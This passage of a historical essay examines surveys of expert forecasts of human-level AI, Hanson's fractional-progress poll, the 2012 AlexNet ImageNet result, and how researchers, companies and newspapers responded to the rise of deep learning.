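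The survey went first, in November 2012, to people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI the year before. Most of them did no technical work, and many doubted large claims about AI. In December it went to people who had just attended two AGI conferences in Oxford, in April 2013 to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and in May to the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

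| Survey | Answers | What the machine must do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 20 | Match people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
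| The same: AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | As above | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| The same: Greek association | 26 of 250 | As above | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The same: most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | As above | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| The same: all four groups | 170 of 549 | As above | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined median of 2040 is misleading. Three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, but the AGI group, which gave 72 of the 170 answers, had a median of 2040 and pulled the combined figure down to match. The most-cited authors' median of 2050 is a better guide to what leading AI researchers thought in 2013, though it comes from only 29 people.

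The medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never", which seven people did for the 50% question and 28 for the 90% question. Both are far smaller shares than the 41% who said never at Dartmouth. But the surveys asked different people, and the Dartmouth organisers asked about every aspect of human intelligence, whereas Müller and Bostrom asked about most jobs. The difference therefore does not show that researchers changed their minds between 2006 and 2013.

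### Which approaches looked promising

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to HLMI. Respondents could choose any number of 17 options. Cognitive science, the study of how minds work, came first with 47.9%. Two options tied for second with 42.0%: algorithms learned from studying the brain, and "integrated cognitive architectures", programs that combine separate parts for functions such as memory and planning. Artificial neural networks came fourth with 39.6%, followed by faster hardware with 37.3% and large data sets with 35.5%. Logic-based systems, the mainstay of older AI, got 21.3%.

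Neural networks, large data sets and fast hardware had won the ImageNet contest, but the ranking doesn't show that AI researchers had failed to notice. Respondents ticked nearly five options each on average, and the first-placed option was ticked by only about 14 more people than the fourth. The question was also about reaching human ability across most professions. A researcher who knew the ImageNet result well could think it settled how to label photographs, yet still expect planning, reasoning and conversation to depend on cognitive science. Deep learning was not listed by name, so someone impressed by it might have ticked "algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience" instead.

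Asking the same people the same question in, say, 2010 and 2014 would have shown any lag, but nobody did this. The AGI-09 survey also covered techniques, but it used a different list and had far fewer respondents.

Müller and Bostrom put the question about methods first so that people would think about what HLMI involved before they guessed a date. They didn't intend it to measure opinion about methods, and they wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance". Some of the answers look careless. About 30 people agreed that "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven ticked "never" for an even chance of HLMI, so most of the 30 either skipped the date question or gave a date for something they had just called unreachable. The 2.6% for Bayesian nets, a popular way of reasoning with probabilities, may be a misprint, since no whole number of answers out of 170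 gives that percentage.

Two in five respondents ticked neural networks, so the approach can't still have been an embarrassment among them, though it wasn't dominant either. Müller and Bostrom found no significant difference between the groups on this question, except on whole brain emulation (copying a brain into software), which 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited authors ticked. But only 29 of the most-cited authors answered, so the survey could easily have missed a ten-point difference on neural networks.

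### Five to ten per cent of the way

In August 2012, shortly before the ImageNet result, the economist Robin Hanson considered in *AI Progress Estimate* how far AI had come in twenty years, as a share of the distance from where it had started to human-level ability. He guessed 5 to 10%, at least in the areas he knew, with no "noticeable acceleration". Hanson had worked in AI until 1993 and had just returned to the annual conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, where researchers present methods based on probability. A few others there who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed with his estimate.

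The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. People judged 26.7% of its sentences to be true of the video and 7.9% to describe something important in it. He called this "actually pretty impressive" for such a hard problem, and he was probably right by the standards of those present.

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years and keeps the same pace, it will need 20/*f* years in total, of which 20/*f* − 20 remain. That leaves 180 years if *f* is 10% and 380 if it is 5%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and might be "a great many centuries" away.

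He kept asking researchers he met the same question about their own subfields, and added their answers to the post until 2017. This table gives most of those answers, taken from the post and from the list in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The years remaining were calculated with the formula.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace | Change of pace |
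|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and others | Probability methods | 5–10% | 180–380 | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | 80 | Not given |
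| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 5% | 380 | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | 380 | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | 380 | Faster in the last 5 years |

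Hanson's method has some merit. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) points out that researchers know more about their own subfield's past than about the future of AI in general, and that people tend to be too optimistic about how soon their own projects will succeed. Hanson didn't ask them for a date. He also asked them to judge each subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't pick out the areas that happened to have done well.

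But the result depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure. Two researchers with much the same impression of their field may answer 5% and 10%, and the formula turns those answers into estimates 200 years apart. The result also depends on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's respondents, and 36 years for a larger survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016.

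The more basic objection is that Hanson's formula assumes a constant pace. Suppose a company starts with one customer, doubles its customers every year and wants 1,024. After five years it has 32, about 3% of its goal. By Hanson's formula, reaching the goal would take 160 years in total, but the company gets there in another five. If AI ability grows this way, it should remain a small fraction of the goal until shortly before reaching it.

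The computing power behind AI research was growing exponentially, roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's post. Another 380 years at "the same pace" therefore seems to mean 19 more thousandfold increases, or a factor of 10<sup>57</sup>. Physical limits would rule that out, and it is vastly more computation than evolution can have needed to produce human brains. So either the growth in computing stops, in which case the past pace is no guide, or much less than 380 years of it is enough. This argument assumes that computing power drives progress. Many AI researchers in 2012 thought that AI mainly lacked ideas, and anyone who holds that view can reject the argument.

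Some of the answers now look worse than others. Mitchell's field includes letter-string puzzles such as "If *a* changes to *ab*, what does *z* change to?" A critic of Hanson's method later tried ten of them on one of OpenAI's language models, and it failed only the one quoted here. Cardie's estimate of 20% for language in twenty years was high by the standards of the poll, but programs gained far more than another 20% in the next ten years. The assumption that the two decades after 2013 would resemble the two before was wrong, even if Cardie judged the earlier two accurately. Hall's and Dollar's answers are harder to check because neither subfield has an agreed measure of human-level ability.

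### Who answered, and who didn't

Nearly everyone in these surveys, apart from the most-cited authors and the Greek association, had gone to an event that interested them or knew the person asking. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) judges that every sample except the most-cited authors had too few AI scientists, too many enthusiasts for human-level AI, or no objective rule for choosing people. An online poll by the entrepreneur Bruce Klein in 2007 had 888 answers, more than all the others combined, but AI Impacts can say little about the respondents except that they were Klein's acquaintances.

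People who believe human-level AI is possible soon are more likely to work on it and to attend a conference about it, so the AGI group's dates are probably too early to represent the field. But in Müller and Bostrom's table, the AGI group's median was only about ten years earlier than the most-cited authors'. The AGI group may not have been much more optimistic than the field, unless the most-cited authors who didn't reply were the sceptical ones.

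Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer. Three did, and the two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than their colleagues' median. Müller and Bostrom found that this didn't support the worry about missing sceptics. But the other 25 still didn't answer, and people who think a question is foolish are the least likely to answer a second request.

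The list of most-cited authors is also biased towards people with long careers, because Müller and Bostrom ranked them by citations in all years. They describe the group as older than the average academic. Researchers who had made their names with other methods in the 1980s and 1990s were probably the slowest to take up neural networks. A list based on citations from the previous five years would have been a better test of what active researchers believed.

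The dates may also reflect little more than uncertainty. Muehlhauser suggests that people with no idea when a technology will arrive put it 10 to 50 years away, because anything sooner seems rash when nobody knows how to do it and anything later seems overconfident. As far as he could judge from a chart, published forecasts of human-level AI had moved back by about a year for every year that passed. In the earliest known survey, in 1972, Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and their median estimate was also 50 years.

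### Whether the dates show that researchers were behind

The error in a median forecast of 2040 or 2050 can't be calculated until HLMI arrives or the date passes. Most of the 10% dates have passed. HLMI didn't arrive by 2020 or 2022, but an event given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. The Dartmouth voters who said "more than 50 years" will be wrong only if machines reach human-level intelligence before 2056.

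The dates don't help measure recognition lag either. Inferring from an answer of "2050" that a researcher hadn't heard of the new results requires knowing what date a well-informed person should have given in 2013, and well-informed people disagreed. An early date also doesn't show that a researcher was following the new results. The AGI group expected HLMI sooner than the most-cited authors did, but nearly half of its members saw promise in copying brains into software, an approach unrelated to ImageNet.

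The claim that progress has not sped up, however, is about the past and can be checked against records. By August 2012 neural networks had revived progress in speech recognition and had beaten people at reading traffic signs, so a researcher who denied that progress had sped up in those areas would have been wrong. The denial was reasonable in other areas, since the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 had shown only small gains, and Hanson limited his own guess to methods based on probability.

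Hanson was wrong to suspect that the estimate was typical. When he wrote, he had consulted people at one conference about one family of methods, which was not the one improving fastest. Mitchell and Shanahan answered in October and December 2012, after the ImageNet result, but they spoke about analogy and knowledge representation, where neural networks had yet to achieve much. Dollar was the first researcher to report acceleration to him, in May 2014. Kelley, Kautz and Legault, who answered in 2015 and 2016, placed its start between 2011 and 2013, a period that includes the first respondents' reports of no acceleration. None of the people Hanson named before 2014 reported on speech or on the recognition of photographs.

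## 2012 to 2014: the ImageNet result and how fast researchers changed their minds

In the autumn of 2012, while Hanson was collecting the first answers to his poll, a neural network won the ImageNet challenge with an error rate more than a third lower than that of the previous year's winner. Hinton had built it with two of his graduate students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. They entered it as SuperVision, but most people now call it AlexNet, after Krizhevsky. The field had thought neural networks outdated for a decade, but a year later most entries in the contest were networks of the same kind as AlexNet.

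### How AlexNet worked

AlexNet was a convolutional network like the ones LeCun had developed for reading digits, but much larger. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe how they built it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their December 2012 paper with an added prologue.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton scaled and cropped each photograph to a square of 256 by 256 pixels and fed the network a patch of 224 by 224. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the input was 150,528 numbers, with no hand-designed features.

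The first layer has 96 filters. Each covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights, and the whole layer has about 35,000. The network applies each filter across the photograph in steps of four pixels and records how strongly it responds at each position. Four more convolutional layers follow. After some of them the network keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which reduces the amount of data and makes the exact position of an edge matter less. In the last three layers, every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. The final layer has 1,000 units, one for each category, and a formula turns their scores into probabilities. The five most probable categories are the network's guesses.

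The network has 650,000 units and 60 million weights, and most of the weights are in the first of the three fully connected layers. Each convolutional layer holds no more than about 1% of the weights, yet the results got worse when Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of these layers. Depth therefore seems to have mattered as well as size.

Training a network this large was slow, and the units themselves were part of the reason. Older networks put each unit's weighted sum through a curve such as tanh, which levels off near 1 when the sum is large. At a sum of 3 the curve is almost flat, and a tiny increase in the sum raises the output by only a hundredth as much. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, so after two such layers the training signal has shrunk to a ten-thousandth. AlexNet used rectified units, which output the sum itself if it is positive and zero otherwise:

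f(x) = max(0, x)

A rectified unit's output has a slope of 1 for every positive input. In a test on a smaller set of photographs, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh units.

The network was also too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one graphics card. Krizhevsky split the filters evenly between two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. This reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a network half as wide on a single card. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

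One training run took five to six days. According to the University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved*, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network, enough time for about 60 full runs. Understanding AI reports that the graphics cards he used were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Even if they were only a hundred times faster, a single run without them would have taken about a year and a half.

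The remaining difficulty was that the network might memorise its examples. A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so the labels on 1.2 million photographs supply about 12 million bits, which is little for setting 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues enlarged the training set, as Simard and colleagues had done with digits in 2003. They cut patches from random positions in each photograph, added mirror images and varied the colours slightly. The 32 positions in each direction and two orientations alone yield 2,048 versions of each photograph. These versions are very similar, so they help far less than 2,048 new photographs would, but without them the researchers would have had to use a much smaller network.

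Their other remedy was dropout, a recently invented technique that switches off a random selection of units each time the network processes a training example. A unit then can't depend on a few particular other units, so it has to learn something useful in many combinations.

### The contest results from 2010 to 2014

With only the supplied training photographs, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 16.4%, almost ten points lower than the next team's 26.2%. People usually cite 15.3% for AlexNet, but ImageNet's published results show that this entry used extra training photographs from the full ImageNet collection, so 16.4% is the fairer figure to compare.

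Six teams entered the main task, and all except the AlexNet team started from hand-designed features. Three strong laboratories came second, third and fourth, with errors of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. None of them improved on the 2011 winner's 25.8%, though the 2011 photographs were somewhat different. In a second task, which also required drawing a box around the object, AlexNet had an error of 33.5% and the next team 50.0%. Nobody entered a neural network in the third task, which was to tell dog breeds apart.

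Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning error rates for the first five years, using the 16.4% figure for 2012. The relative falls in this table were calculated from those rates.

| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Fall from the year before | Convolutional networks among the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | None |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | None |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | One team of six |
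| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | The "vast majority" |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | "Almost all" teams |

### Florence, October 2012

The organisers announced the winners at a workshop in Florence during the European Conference on Computer Vision. KubeDojo's *The ImageNet Smash*, an online history, dates the entry deadline to 30 September, the first results for participants to 8 October and the workshop to 12 October. If these dates are right, most of the audience had no more than a few days' warning.

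Fei-Fei Li, who had started the contest, had planned to stay home in California with her baby, but she flew to Italy when she saw the scores. Her first reaction was disbelief. "Most of us saw the neural network as a dusty artifact," she wrote in her memoir, as quoted by Understanding AI.

Krizhevsky presented the network to a room so full that people had to stand. According to Cade Metz, LeCun then stood up and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", and added, "This is proof." Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in their prologue that at about this time the leading computer-vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

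Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at Berkeley, wrote in 2017 that he had been one of the sceptics. Before 2012, he and his colleagues did not think neural networks could compete with the features they designed by hand, and they regarded MNIST and similar data sets as toys. Malik told Hinton that convincing vision researchers would require results on the real-world data sets they used themselves. He likes to think that this conversation helped to inspire AlexNet.

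Malik, who was in the room in Florence, recalls that everyone was impressed but that people disagreed about how much the result meant. Labelling a whole photograph is only one of a vision system's tasks, and it was unclear whether the method could also find and outline several objects in one picture. Other laboratories might fail to reproduce the result, and researchers still worried about local minima.

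These were sensible questions, and experiments could answer the first two. Malik writes that sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories and that the evidence was clear within a year or two. Ross Girshick and colleagues, for example, adapted AlexNet to find objects in pictures and beat the existing methods on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark that vision researchers already trusted. Students and company engineers learned to train such networks and got reproducible results. Nobody found a convincing theoretical answer to the question about local minima, but most people stopped asking it.

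Malik, Li and Metz all published their accounts years later, when everybody knew the outcome, and LeCun's words are quoted second-hand. Malik's account deserves the most trust because it doesn't flatter him.

### How quickly researchers switched

In a 2022 interview with VentureBeat, Hinton said that "pretty much all the computer vision research had switched to neural nets" by 2013. He contrasted this with 2007, when two papers on deep learning were considered too many for one conference. The University of Toronto claims more broadly that very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards. Both Hinton and the university have an interest in AlexNet's reputation, and neither gives figures.

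The contest entries support Hinton's claim about the people who took part, but they don't show that those people had changed their minds. The official results for 2012 list seven teams across the three tasks. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014. Even if all six teams that used hand-designed features in 2012 had returned in 2013 with the same methods, they would have made up only a quarter of the field. Many of the new entrants may never have held the old view, and researchers who still held it may have stayed away because they expected to lose.

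Publication counts cover far more people. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, estimated how often AI researchers published on each of the main machine-learning techniques from 1993 to 2018. Work on neural networks began growing rapidly in 2013. Work on the other techniques shrank as a share of the expanding field, but its volume neither grew nor collapsed, so the profession as a whole doesn't seem to have abandoned its methods. A steady number of papers on support vector machines could mean that most of their users carried on as before while newcomers and a minority of converts built up deep learning. It could also mean that many users switched to deep learning and other people took their places. Telling which happened would require following individual researchers.

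*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of researchers during this period, also dates the start of the change to 2013. LeCun, Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations that year as a venue for deep learning research. The conference is weaker evidence than the publication counts because its founders already believed in deep learning and may have started planning it before the ImageNet scores were released.

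Other sciences followed later. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of publication records, finds that since 2015 work using deep learning and AI has grown faster than scientific output as a whole in all four broad domains it covers, while simpler statistical techniques such as linear regression have stagnated or fallen behind. Doctors and social scientists had less reason to hurry, since good results on photographs of dogs and lorries were weak evidence that the methods would work on their own data, and many wanted to explain relationships as well as predict outcomes.

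It is harder to tell when researchers in other branches of AI changed their minds. A reader who commented on the Understanding AI article had worked on knowledge representation and automated reasoning for more than 30 years, and admitted that he had never thought neural networks capable of anything beyond recognising characters. He didn't say when he changed his mind. Others knew of the results at once but doubted how far the method would go. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in a magazine article of November 2012 that VentureBeat quotes, granted that Hinton had "built a better ladder" but doubted that it led to the moon. Marcus had no recognition lag, and he still held this view in 2022.

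The lag was short for vision researchers. The ImageNet result became public in October 2012, and most entrants had adopted the method by the next contest. A year is about as fast as an academic field can move, because people have to learn the technique, run experiments and publish the results. Krizhevsky had made the method easier to adopt by releasing his GPU code.

### How quickly companies moved

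Google was faster. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company with no product so that a larger firm could buy it and employ them. Google bought it within months of the contest for $44 million, according to Understanding AI. By 2014 Facebook had its own AI laboratory, directed by LeCun.

Google knew about neural networks before AlexNet. One of Hinton's students had already brought the speech work there, and in June 2012, four months before AlexNet was presented in Florence, researchers at Google's X laboratory had trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 processors. It learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos. AlexNet needed only two graphics cards, so Google may have paid partly for the skill to get such results from so little equipment.

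Companies had less to lose than universities by acting on the result, so their faster response doesn't show that they understood it better. Google could spend $44 million on a method that might fail and hardly be affected by the loss. A professor who had spent 15 years designing features would have to give up most of what made her an expert and teach her students a technique she didn't yet know. She might be as convinced as the buyer at Google and still take longer to act.

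Investors in Nvidia, which made the cards, seem to have missed the news entirely. The stock market valued the company at less than $10 billion in 2012, and its value passed $3 trillion in 2024. To predict that rise, an investor in 2012 would have had to foresee far more than the result of one contest.

### Why the result was so persuasive

Koch and Peterson, sociologists of science, give most of the credit to benchmarks. In most sciences, they argue, a claim wins acceptance slowly, as other researchers try it out, weigh its accuracy against its simplicity, cost and theoretical interest, and decide whether to adopt it. AI worked this way until the 1980s, and rival schools argued for years without settling anything. DARPA then wanted to know what it was getting for its money. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager there, proposed that researchers compete on the same previously unseen speech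 recordings, and that the program that transcribed the most words correctly should win.

The first contest, in 1987, set a program built on linguistic rules against a statistical one of a kind that linguists had derided as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly, possibly by luck, but it won easily the following year, when five more teams competed. Speech researchers got used to settling such arguments by score, and the practice spread to computer vision and other fields. By 2012 vision researchers saw a small improvement in a score as routine and a large one as a sign that somebody had found something new, and a gap of ten points was clearly large.

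In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson also argues that without ImageNet and similar benchmarks, the change might have taken many more years, or might still not have happened, because there was so much stigma around deep learning.

A winning score can't have been enough by itself, because neural networks had won contests before, including the traffic-sign contest of 2011, without persuading vision researchers to change. The Computer History Museum notes that earlier results on smaller data sets had not persuaded the field. Malik's advice to Hinton suggests that the sceptics also had to accept the contest as a fair test of their own problem. Wilson likewise specifies a benchmark "the community broadly understood".

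It also helped that the ImageNet organisers had not released the labels for the 2012 test photographs. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that statisticians recommend locking test data away, while machine-learning researchers publish theirs for repeated use. People can then adjust a program until it does well on one particular test and nowhere else. With the labels withheld, it was hard to suspect AlexNet of this.

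Koch and Peterson offer a second reason, based on career incentives. When papers need high scores to get published, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the method with the best score. After October 2012 that method was a deep network. Researchers could therefore switch to deep networks to protect their careers without changing their minds, which may explain some of the speed of the switch.

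In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli argue that a method is best only by some standard, and that the standard changed as deep learning rose. They therefore object to treating its rise as objective progress. Deep learning does well where data and computing power are plentiful, and as it spread, researchers came to judge methods mainly under those conditions. The reviewers who rejected LeCun's paper wanted insight, and AlexNet would have failed that standard too. It won because the contest scored entries only on their errors.

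This is a fair description of what was lost, but it explains the years after 2012 better than 2012 itself. The ImageNet contest had scored entries by their errors since 2010, and all its entrants had accepted that rule before a neural network benefited from it. Vision researchers had preferred hand-designed features partly because they believed those features gave better scores. When that turned out to be false, keeping those features would have meant accepting ten more errors in every hundred photographs, and researchers would have had to value insight very highly to do that.

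Cardon and colleagues describe the change as part of a much older dispute between two approaches to AI. Symbolic researchers wrote rules and facts for a machine to reason with, while connectionists built neural networks that would learn from examples. The symbolic approach dominated for decades, and Cardon and colleagues write that connectionists were "mocked and ostracized". Large data sets and fast computers then revived the learning machines that cyberneticians had imagined in the 1940s and 1950s, and the connectionists took over the name "artificial intelligence".

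This is a convincing account of AI over 60 years, and it helps to explain why the commenter who had worked on automated reasoning was so surprised. It fits the people in Florence less well. The five teams that AlexNet beat also used statistics to train programs on examples, unlike symbolic researchers. Their disagreement was narrower, about whether people or machines should choose the features, so they had less to give up. That may be one reason they changed their minds so much faster than the history of the larger dispute would suggest.

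### A jump or a continuation

Schmidhuber argues that the contests his group won in 2011 belong in this history. If he is right, AlexNet was the next step in a series, and researchers should have noticed the progress earlier.

He has a strong case on the technique. AlexNet's basic design was LeCun's. Krizhevsky and colleagues compare their arrangement of two graphics cards to a network by Cireşan, of Schmidhuber's group, and cite the same work as a precedent for enlarging the training set. According to VentureBeat, Cireşan and his co-authors had reported large improvements on several image collections at CVPR earlier in 2012. Rectified units and dropout were newer, but other papers had already introduced them.

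The winning error rate on ImageNet fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points the next year. Nothing in the first two contests would have led anyone to expect so large a drop. But in relative terms the fall in 2014 was larger still, so 2012 looks more like the year the pace changed than a single leap. Krizhevsky and colleagues had expected further progress, writing in their paper that their results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Errors did keep falling, although later winners also improved the design.

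Whether vision researchers were late depends on which of these results should have convinced them. Most adopted the method about two years after the traffic-sign contest of 2011, and one year after the ImageNet result was presented in Florence. The later starting date seems fairer for Malik, who had said what evidence would change his mind and accepted it when it came. It is too generous to the reviewers who rejected LeCun's paper because it used a neural network, since no score could have overcome that objection.

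## 2009 to 2016: newspaper coverage and public opinion

The New York Times covered deep learning before most vision researchers took it up. On 25 June 2012, more than three months before the Florence workshop, technology reporter John Markoff's *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?* (2012) described the network that Google had trained on YouTube videos. The article used the term "deep learning" and quoted LeCun, who called it "the hottest thing in the speech recognition field these days". When the newspaper put the subject on its front page in November, only one of the six teams in the latest ImageNet contest had used the method.

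Few people outside the field would have recognised the term "deep learning". Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, dates the popularity of both the name and the approach to 2012. There is much less evidence about what the public made of the news than about when newspapers printed it.

### The first newspaper reports

Google's researchers had shown their network ten million still images, one from each of ten million videos, without telling it what they contained. Part of the network came to respond to cats. This was easy to explain and rather funny, and other outlets repeated it. Owano (2012) covered it for Phys.org the next day in *Google team*. Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* took its quotations from the Times, so counting outlets would overstate how many journalists had looked into the subject.

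The front-page article, Markoff's *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (2012), appeared online on 23 November. It reported that Hinton's students had won a contest, sponsored by the drug company Merck, to predict which molecules might make effective drugs. They had entered at the last minute and used no specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets. The article also described a lecture that Microsoft's head of research, Richard Rashid, had given in Tianjin while a program displayed his words in English, translated them into Chinese and spoke the translation in an imitation of his voice. Rashid said that the company's new speech recogniser made 30% fewer errors than earlier ones and called this the most dramatic improvement since 1979, though Fortner had declared in 2010 that progress of that kind was over.

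The table compares the dates of the main results and these early reports. The last two rows cover articles about deep learning in general, so their delays are measured from the announcement of the ImageNet result in Florence.

| Result | When it became public | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's speech results | Late 2009 | Times, 25 June 2012, on Microsoft's later speech work | About two and a half years |
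| Traffic-sign contest | 2011 | Times, 23 November 2012 | 11 to 23 months |
| Google's cat network | December 2011, online | Times, 25 June 2012 | About six months |
| Merck contest | October 2012 | Times, 23 November 2012 | Three to eight weeks |
| Microsoft's lecture in Tianjin | October 2012 | Times, 23 November 2012 | Three to eight weeks |
| Deep learning in general | 12 October 2012 | Marcus, The New Yorker, November 2012 | Seven weeks at most |
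| Deep learning in general | 12 October 2012 | MIT Technology Review, 23 April 2013 | About six months |

The six-month figure for the cat network is harsh on reporters, few of whom look through preprints. Google's researchers presented their paper at a conference in Edinburgh that opened on 26 June, the day after Markoff's article went online, so there was no delay if the count starts from the conference. The two and a half years for speech is harder to excuse, although a system that only matched the old one in 2009 was not much of a news story.

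The front-page article doesn't mention the ImageNet result, although Markoff interviewed Hinton for the article and it appeared six weeks after Florence. *For Web Images, Creating New Technology to Seek and Find* (2012), which Markoff had published on 19 November, is about ImageNet itself. It explains how Fei-Fei Li built the collection and notes that more than 300 scientific publications had used or cited it, but it doesn't mention the contest or the team from Toronto.

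Markoff reported promptly that deep learning was advancing on several fronts, but he left out the photo-labelling result that most people now treat as the turning point. The omission was understandable, because in November 2012 nobody could be sure that a contest in labelling photographs would matter more than one in finding drugs, and a newspaper reader would probably have cared more about the drugs. Anthony Goldbloom, whose company Kaggle ran the Merck drug contest, told Markoff that its result was "really breathtaking", above all because deep learning had won on a data set where people wouldn't have expected it to. The set was fairly small, and Markoff explained that neural networks usually do well only with very large ones.

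MIT Technology Review (2013) named deep learning one of its ten breakthrough technologies. The list also included smart watches, "temporary social media" and ultra-efficient solar power. The magazine's editor, Jason Pontin, said the choices grew out of the previous year's reporting, so the editors had probably noticed deep learning some time before the list came out in April. Including deep learning doesn't show that they thought it more important than the other technologies.

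Markoff wrote all three of the Times articles, so they are better evidence about him than about the press. His sources were also few and well placed. LeCun appears in both of the articles on deep learning, Ng was a source for the first and Hinton for the second. IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012), a notice from a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, mentions that the three men had organised a summer school on deep learning there that year. A reporter who talked to them would hear the news early, but from people who had believed in neural networks for decades.

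Markoff reported researchers' doubts. In June, Ng told him it would be fantastic if bigger versions of existing algorithms were enough, but his gut feeling was that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet". In November, Markoff reminded readers that earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI had collapsed, but in the same article Hinton said that one only needed to keep making the networks bigger and faster, and that there was "no looking back now". Marcus gave a critic's view in The New Yorker the same month.

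### How much readers could learn

Readers of all three articles would have had trouble telling how good Google's network was. In June Markoff wrote that it had roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier programs at recognising 20,000 kinds of object. On 19 November he wrote that it did "almost twice as well", and four days later that it did 70% better. Only the last article gave its actual accuracy, 15.8%.

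The network was therefore wrong about 84% of the time. If 15.8% was a 70% improvement, the best earlier program had been right about 9.3% of the time. Both results were far better than chance. Random guessing among 20,000 categories would be right 0.005% of the time, and the network was right about 3,000 times as often. But a reader in June who learned only that accuracy had doubled might have imagined a machine that could name most things it was shown.

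Coverage of the traffic-sign result was clearer. The winning program identified 99.46% of the signs correctly, while 32 people averaged 98.84%. The best of them scored 99.22%, and the program made about 30% fewer errors than that person. Markoff reported all three scores and said that machines had beaten people only in "certain limited recognition tests". His account was accurate and more careful than many later ones.

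The coverage also contained mistakes. The November article on ImageNet described it as a system that Google's researchers had tested on a huge collection of labelled photos, but ImageNet was the collection. Two days later, *Developing New Ways to Search for Web Images* (Steed, 2012) repeated the mistake on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research in the United States. The front-page article originally gave the number of molecules in the Merck contest as 15, which the Times corrected to thousands on 29 November. Such mistakes are common when reporters cover unfamiliar subjects, and Steed's post suggests that ImageNet was unfamiliar even to some people who worked for computer scientists.

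### Competition from Watson and Siri

Other kinds of AI were easier to notice. In Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus lists successive fashions in AI, naming IBM's Watson for 2011 and deep learning from 2012 onwards. Anyone who watched Watson win a quiz on television could see what it had done. The Times was still writing about Watson in 2013, by which time IBM had adapted it to help doctors with diagnoses.

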